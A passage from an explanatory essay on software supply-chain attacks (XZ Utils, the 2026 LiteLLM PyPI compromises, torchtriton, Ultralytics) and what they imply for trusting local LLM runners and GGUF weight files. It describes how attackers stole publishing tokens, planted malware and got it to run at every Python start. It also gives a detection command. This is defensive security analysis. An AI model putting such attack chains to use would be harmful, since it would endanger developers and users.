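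2. The script checks that it is on 64-bit Linux for Intel or AMD processors, with the usual compiler, and that someone is building a Debian or RPM package. Only then does it add the attacker's code to liblzma. An investigator who compiled the library by hand would probably have got a clean copy.
3. The SSH server on the finished system loads liblzma. OpenSSH doesn't need this library, but Debian and several other distributions add a feature that brings it in through systemd, the program that starts Linux services.
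4. The attacker's code replaces a function that checks keys during login, so it runs before the server has decided whether to let the visitor in.

Freund was not looking for any of this. SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time, and a memory checker called Valgrind was reporting errors. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807:

0.807 − 0.299 = 0.508 seconds

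Freund first suspected Debian's package, but then traced the delay to the original project. The backdoor in version 5.6.0 had already caused Valgrind errors and crashes on some systems, and version 5.6.1 contained workarounds for them.

The two versions came out in late February and on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), so the backdoor was in public releases for about a month. Few distributions had adopted them, mostly in pre-release versions. Had it gone undetected for a few more months, the backdoor might have reached the stable releases that run on servers.

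### LiteLLM, March 2026: a stolen publishing token

LiteLLM, the library behind one of the unexplained connections in Open WebUI, gives programs one interface to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The code on GitHub was unaffected. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI blocked them.

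The attacker had obtained the publishing token through a security tool. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua that looks for known flaws. On 19 March, attackers changed version tags in one of Trivy's repositories so that they pointed to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the scanner reach the token:

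- The build did not ask for one fixed version of Trivy.
- Long-lived publishing credentials were in environment variables.
- All steps of the build shared one environment, so a scanner could read credentials meant for the publishing step.

Aqua had a similar problem. It had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones.

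The malicious packages collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs commands in such files every time it starts, whether or not a program uses LiteLLM. (PyTorch weight files can have the same ending, but they are unrelated.)

A bug in this file exposed the attack. The malware started a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to report the attack, after this happened on his computer. Without the bug, the packages might have stayed up much longer.

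People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pinned the version of every dependency. Others could get the malware without choosing LiteLLM themselves, by installing an agent program that depended on it.

The number of victims is uncertain. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 company domains, but a domain's presence in the archive doesn't show that the attackers got into that company's systems. According to an August analysis reported by SOCRadar, the exposure began before the 40 minutes on PyPI.

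### LiteLLM, October 2026: the official release process

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In October, this improved process published malware. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give this sequence:

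- 27 May: someone at LiteLLM puts a configuration file with the master key to an internal agent platform in a public repository. The team removes the file and notes that it has to revoke the key, but doesn't do so.
- 10 October: the attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation.
- The following days: the attacker runs build jobs that reveal further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
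- 21 October: the attacker turns off the protection on the release repository and makes it fetch the code from somewhere else. One stolen token starts the release and another approves it.

The exposed key had remained valid for 136 days when the attacker used it. That week, LiteLLM had also relaxed the rule about the office laptop to release bug fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have turned the rule off anyway with the owner's token, but using two engineers' accounts looked more normal in the logs.

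Some news reports give a different cause because LiteLLM at first suspected the tokens had leaked through log files. The company corrected this on 23 October.

LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, so the signature was valid. But Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build record named the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real project is `BerriAI/litellm`. A user who compared the two names could have noticed the extra hyphen. LiteLLM's official source code for that version contained no malware.

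The malware again ran whenever Python started. Running `pip` to look for it would also have started it, because `pip` is a Python program. This command searches a Mac or Linux machine for files from both attacks without using Python:

```shell
find ~ /usr /opt \( -name "cook.pth" -o -name "litellm_init.pth" \
  -o -name "litellm-1.107.0.dist-info" \) 2>/dev/null
```

If the check finds anything, the user should treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. An empty result is weaker evidence that the machine is clean, since the malware may have removed its traces.

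Several security companies spotted the package within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. LiteLLM's team noticed more than an hour later, because it was before 6 a.m. in California. PyPI stopped offering the package at 13:23 UTC, 104 minutes after its release. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people with access to them.

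Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. This can be compared with normal use. LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, so in 104 minutes one would expect:

23,000,000 ÷ 10,080 minutes × 104 ≈ 237,000 downloads

49,000 ÷ 237,000 ≈ 21%

If traffic was normal that day, about four in five downloads were of other versions, probably because most users and build servers had requested a specific one. The 49,000 are also downloads, not people. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in.

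### Torchtriton and Ultralytics

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's daily test builds needed a package of the same name, which the developers kept on their own server, but `pip` gave priority to the copy on PyPI. For five days, people who used `pip` to install a test build on Linux could get the attacker's version. It collected system details and files from the user's home folder and sent them out in DNS lookups, which some firewall rules let through.

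In December 2024, two versions of the Python package from Ultralytics, which makes YOLO models, installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The company removed them and released a clean version, but users soon reported malware in two newer versions, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. TechRadar attributes the uploads to a break-in at the project's PyPI account, but PyPI traced the first pair to the project's automated build and the second to a publishing token that was still valid.

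### The five cases side by side

| Case | Where the harmful part hid | Would source review have shown it? | How long it was live | How it was found | Who was reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | test files, and a build step only in the release archive | probably not | about a month | slow SSH logins | mostly users of pre-release Linux versions |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | packages on PyPI | no | about 40 minutes | a bug in the malware used up a user's memory | unknown; stolen data linked to 2,488 company domains |
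| LiteLLM, October 2026 | package and container images from a lookalike repository | no | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 as container images | security companies, within six minutes | about 49,000 downloads |
| torchtriton, 2022 | a package with the same name on PyPI | no | five days | unclear | Linux users of PyTorch's test builds |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | packages on PyPI | no | hours | users' reports | unknown |

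Reading the project's public source code would not have been enough in any of these cases. For XZ Utils, a very suspicious reviewer might have asked why no test used the two new test files, but the files were unreadable and the line that activated them was missing from the repository. Comparing the published package with the source was a more useful check. This is a reason for the person with the contracts to compile llama.cpp from its repository, or to use a distribution's version, if they want to benefit from someone's review of the code.

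These times support waiting briefly before updating. Someone who ignored all releases less than 24 hours old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and probably the one on Ultralytics. That delay would not have helped against torchtriton or XZ Utils.

The risk also depends on how often someone installs the newest version. In 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for 40 + 104 = 144 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of hitting one of them with a single installation at a random time is:

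144 ÷ 525,600 = 1 in 3,650

For someone who installs every week, the risk is 52 in 3,650, or about 1.4% a year. A build server that installed the newest version every hour would certainly have installed the October malware, because it was available for more than an hour. People who update a laptop now and then are much less exposed to such short attacks than companies with automated builds.

The table lists only discovered attacks, and two of them were found because the malicious code slowed down or crashed a machine. A backdoor without such side effects could stay in use for years undetected, so the times probably understate how long a careful attack can last.

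### What local runners share with these projects

Local runners have the same weaknesses that let attackers into these projects. llama.cpp depends partly on volunteers, and a small team can take hours to react when a malicious release appears at night. An attacker who stole the right account or token from a llama.cpp or Ollama maintainer could also publish a release that looks official.

The attack on Trivy is especially relevant to llama.cpp, whose February 2026 release instructions also fetched some build tools by tag. Fetching each tool by its commit hash would prevent such an attack.

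Dependencies are a smaller problem for llama.cpp itself, because it needs few outside libraries. The software around it can need hundreds. Open WebUI, for example, has used LiteLLM, which many agent programs also install. A person who uses llama.cpp's own chat window to read contracts therefore has to trust fewer outside developers than one who adds a large Python application for searching documents. Anyone who needs such an application should install fixed versions and keep it in the sandbox with the runner.

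None of the published audits by Archibald, Tokarev and Itach, or Sen and colleagues reports a backdoor in an official release of llama.cpp or Ollama. This is weak evidence that the releases are clean, because the auditors read source code or tested for known kinds of flaw, and neither method would have caught the attacks in the table. Ruling out a planted change in a particular release would require a reproducible build.

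### Where local runners differ

The largest difference from other free software is that local runners have a second supply chain, for weight files. The XZ attacker needed about two years to gain the right to publish a release, whereas anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a file under a well-known model's name the same day. PyPI also accepts uploads from anyone, but its users mostly want a project's official package. People who want a model in GGUF format often have to get it from someone other than its maker, so an unfamiliar uploader is less of a warning sign.

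Weight files are also harder to inspect. The XZ attacker hid a program in two test files, which reviewers ignored because nobody expects to understand compressed data. A weight file contains several gigabytes of data that is just as unreadable. But the hidden XZ files had no effect until a build step unpacked them, and the programs hidden in two GGUF models in November 2026 had none until a user ran a command. It is therefore worth checking the small, readable parts of a download, even though nobody can check the weights.

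Frequent releases make it harder to review builds and to publish them safely. llama.cpp produces about 15 builds a day, or some 450 a month, and nobody outside the project is likely to compare each one with its source. LiteLLM's team loosened its approval rule to release more often. However, a malicious build reaches fewer people if the next one replaces it within hours than if it stays current for months.

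The developers wrote llama.cpp's loader for speed, and a malicious weight file can exploit a mistake in it even if the attacker hasn't compromised the project itself. Web browsers and video players have the same problem because they also use fast C and C++ code to read files from strangers. But the major browsers have had many years of large-scale fuzzing, and they run the code that reads web pages in a sandbox. llama.cpp dates from 2023 and leaves sandboxing to the user.

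llama.cpp is about as risky as other popular free software from a small team, so a person who already trusts their Linux distribution and a few Python packages has little reason to treat it as a special danger. They have good reason to be stricter about the model, because the weight files add a risk that most free software doesn't have.

### Do many eyes make code safer?

Supporters of open source often argue that it is safer because anyone can read the code. The programmer Eric Raymond summed this up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." People on both sides cite XZ Utils.

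The discovery supports the claim, since Freund had no connection to the project and found the backdoor before it had spread widely. He could trace the delay from the SSH server into liblzma, compare the release archive with the repository, and publish the evidence. Florian Weimer and Vegard Nossum quickly helped, Weimer by extracting the malicious code and Nossum by writing a script that let administrators check their machines. If the program had been closed, Freund could still have measured the half-second delay, but explaining it would have been much harder.

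Yet the test files were in a public repository for weeks, and nobody who read the code raised an alarm. Openness also helped the attacker, because the project accepted work from someone known only by name. Freund says odd symptoms led to the discovery, and writes, "I am *not* a security researcher". The attacker's code caused a half-second delay, and without it Freund might never have looked.

The XZ Utils backdoor is better evidence that being able to investigate code is useful than that people actually read it. Much of Linux relied on the library, but few people reviewed it. Llama.cpp probably has few reviewers too. Hundreds of projects build on it, and most of their developers use the engine without reading its loader.

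The number of people reading the code also matters less than whether anyone checks the packages that users install. Thousands of people could have reviewed LiteLLM's source code on 21 October without finding the malware, because it was only in the packages. A few automated scanners that examined the packages found it in six minutes. They recognised it because it stole passwords and loaded more code, but they might have taken much longer to notice a subtle change in how a program checks a key.

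### How AI changes the speed of discovery and attack

Language models can now read much of the code that people never got round to reading. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP is the programming language behind much of the web, and its source code has been public since the 1990s. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at Wiz as saying that the flaws had been there for decades. Exploiting them took a chain of steps that was close to the limit of what people could work out, and AI models made this much easier.

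The company Calif found one PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently found that flaw and another with tools that included the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the-geek.ru's *ИИ нашёл критические уязвимости в PHP*. Both teams used publicly available models and found the same long-standing flaw at nearly the same time, so attackers with those models can find it too. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but a quiet attacker would have left little evidence, and OpenAI has an interest in the claim.

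According to the headline of Constantin's article, the flaws were in 70% of websites. About 69% of sites whose server language is known use PHP, but some of them had other protection, and installing the fix protected the rest. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, soon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws. Some public bodies in Finland and the Netherlands temporarily restricted access to their sites.

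Less than a month later, another PHP release fixed 18 flaws with CVE numbers and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Several were use-after-free errors, as was one of the two original flaws. Tokarev and Itach found the same kind of error in llama.cpp's server, so a similar series of discoveries there would not be surprising.

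Using AI models to find flaws should help users in the long run, because developers can fix what the models find. In the short run, each fix also helps attackers, who can study an open-source fix, such as the one for Bleeding Llama, to work out how to attack the old version. Specialists could always do this, but it took them time, and many users updated in the meantime. A model can do it much faster, leaving users less time to update.

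LiteLLM (2026) gives this as the reason for the private registry it announced six days after the October attack. It will provide fixes for the most severe flaws there before releasing them publicly. PHP's developers did something similar when they gave Linux distributions the fixes in advance. Both approaches protect some users earlier but leave the others unaware of a flaw that more and more people know about. A fix is also more likely to leak as more people receive it early.

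PHP servers have to accept requests from strangers, so their owners had to update immediately. The person with the contracts can wait a day before updating a runner that accepts no outside connections. But if the release fixes the GGUF loader, they should install it before opening a new model.

### Closed-source runners

LM Studio would be harder to attack the way Jia Tan attacked XZ Utils, because strangers can't contribute to its code. An attacker would have to get hired or take over an employee's account. But stolen credentials and hijacked build systems threaten closed software just as much. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds added a backdoor to its closed-source network software, and thousands of customers installed it as a signed update.

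LM Studio also inherits any flaws and malicious changes in llama.cpp that its developers don't notice. Its terms of service limit reverse engineering, which deters honest auditors more than attackers. A researcher with AI tools can search llama.cpp's code for flaws and publish a correction the same day. The company has to do this itself for the closed part of LM Studio, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it searches.

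For the person with the contracts, the difference matters most when something looks wrong. If llama.cpp suddenly takes half a second longer to start, they or someone they ask can look for the reason in the code. With LM Studio, they can report a similar delay to the company and keep the application off the network until they get an answer.
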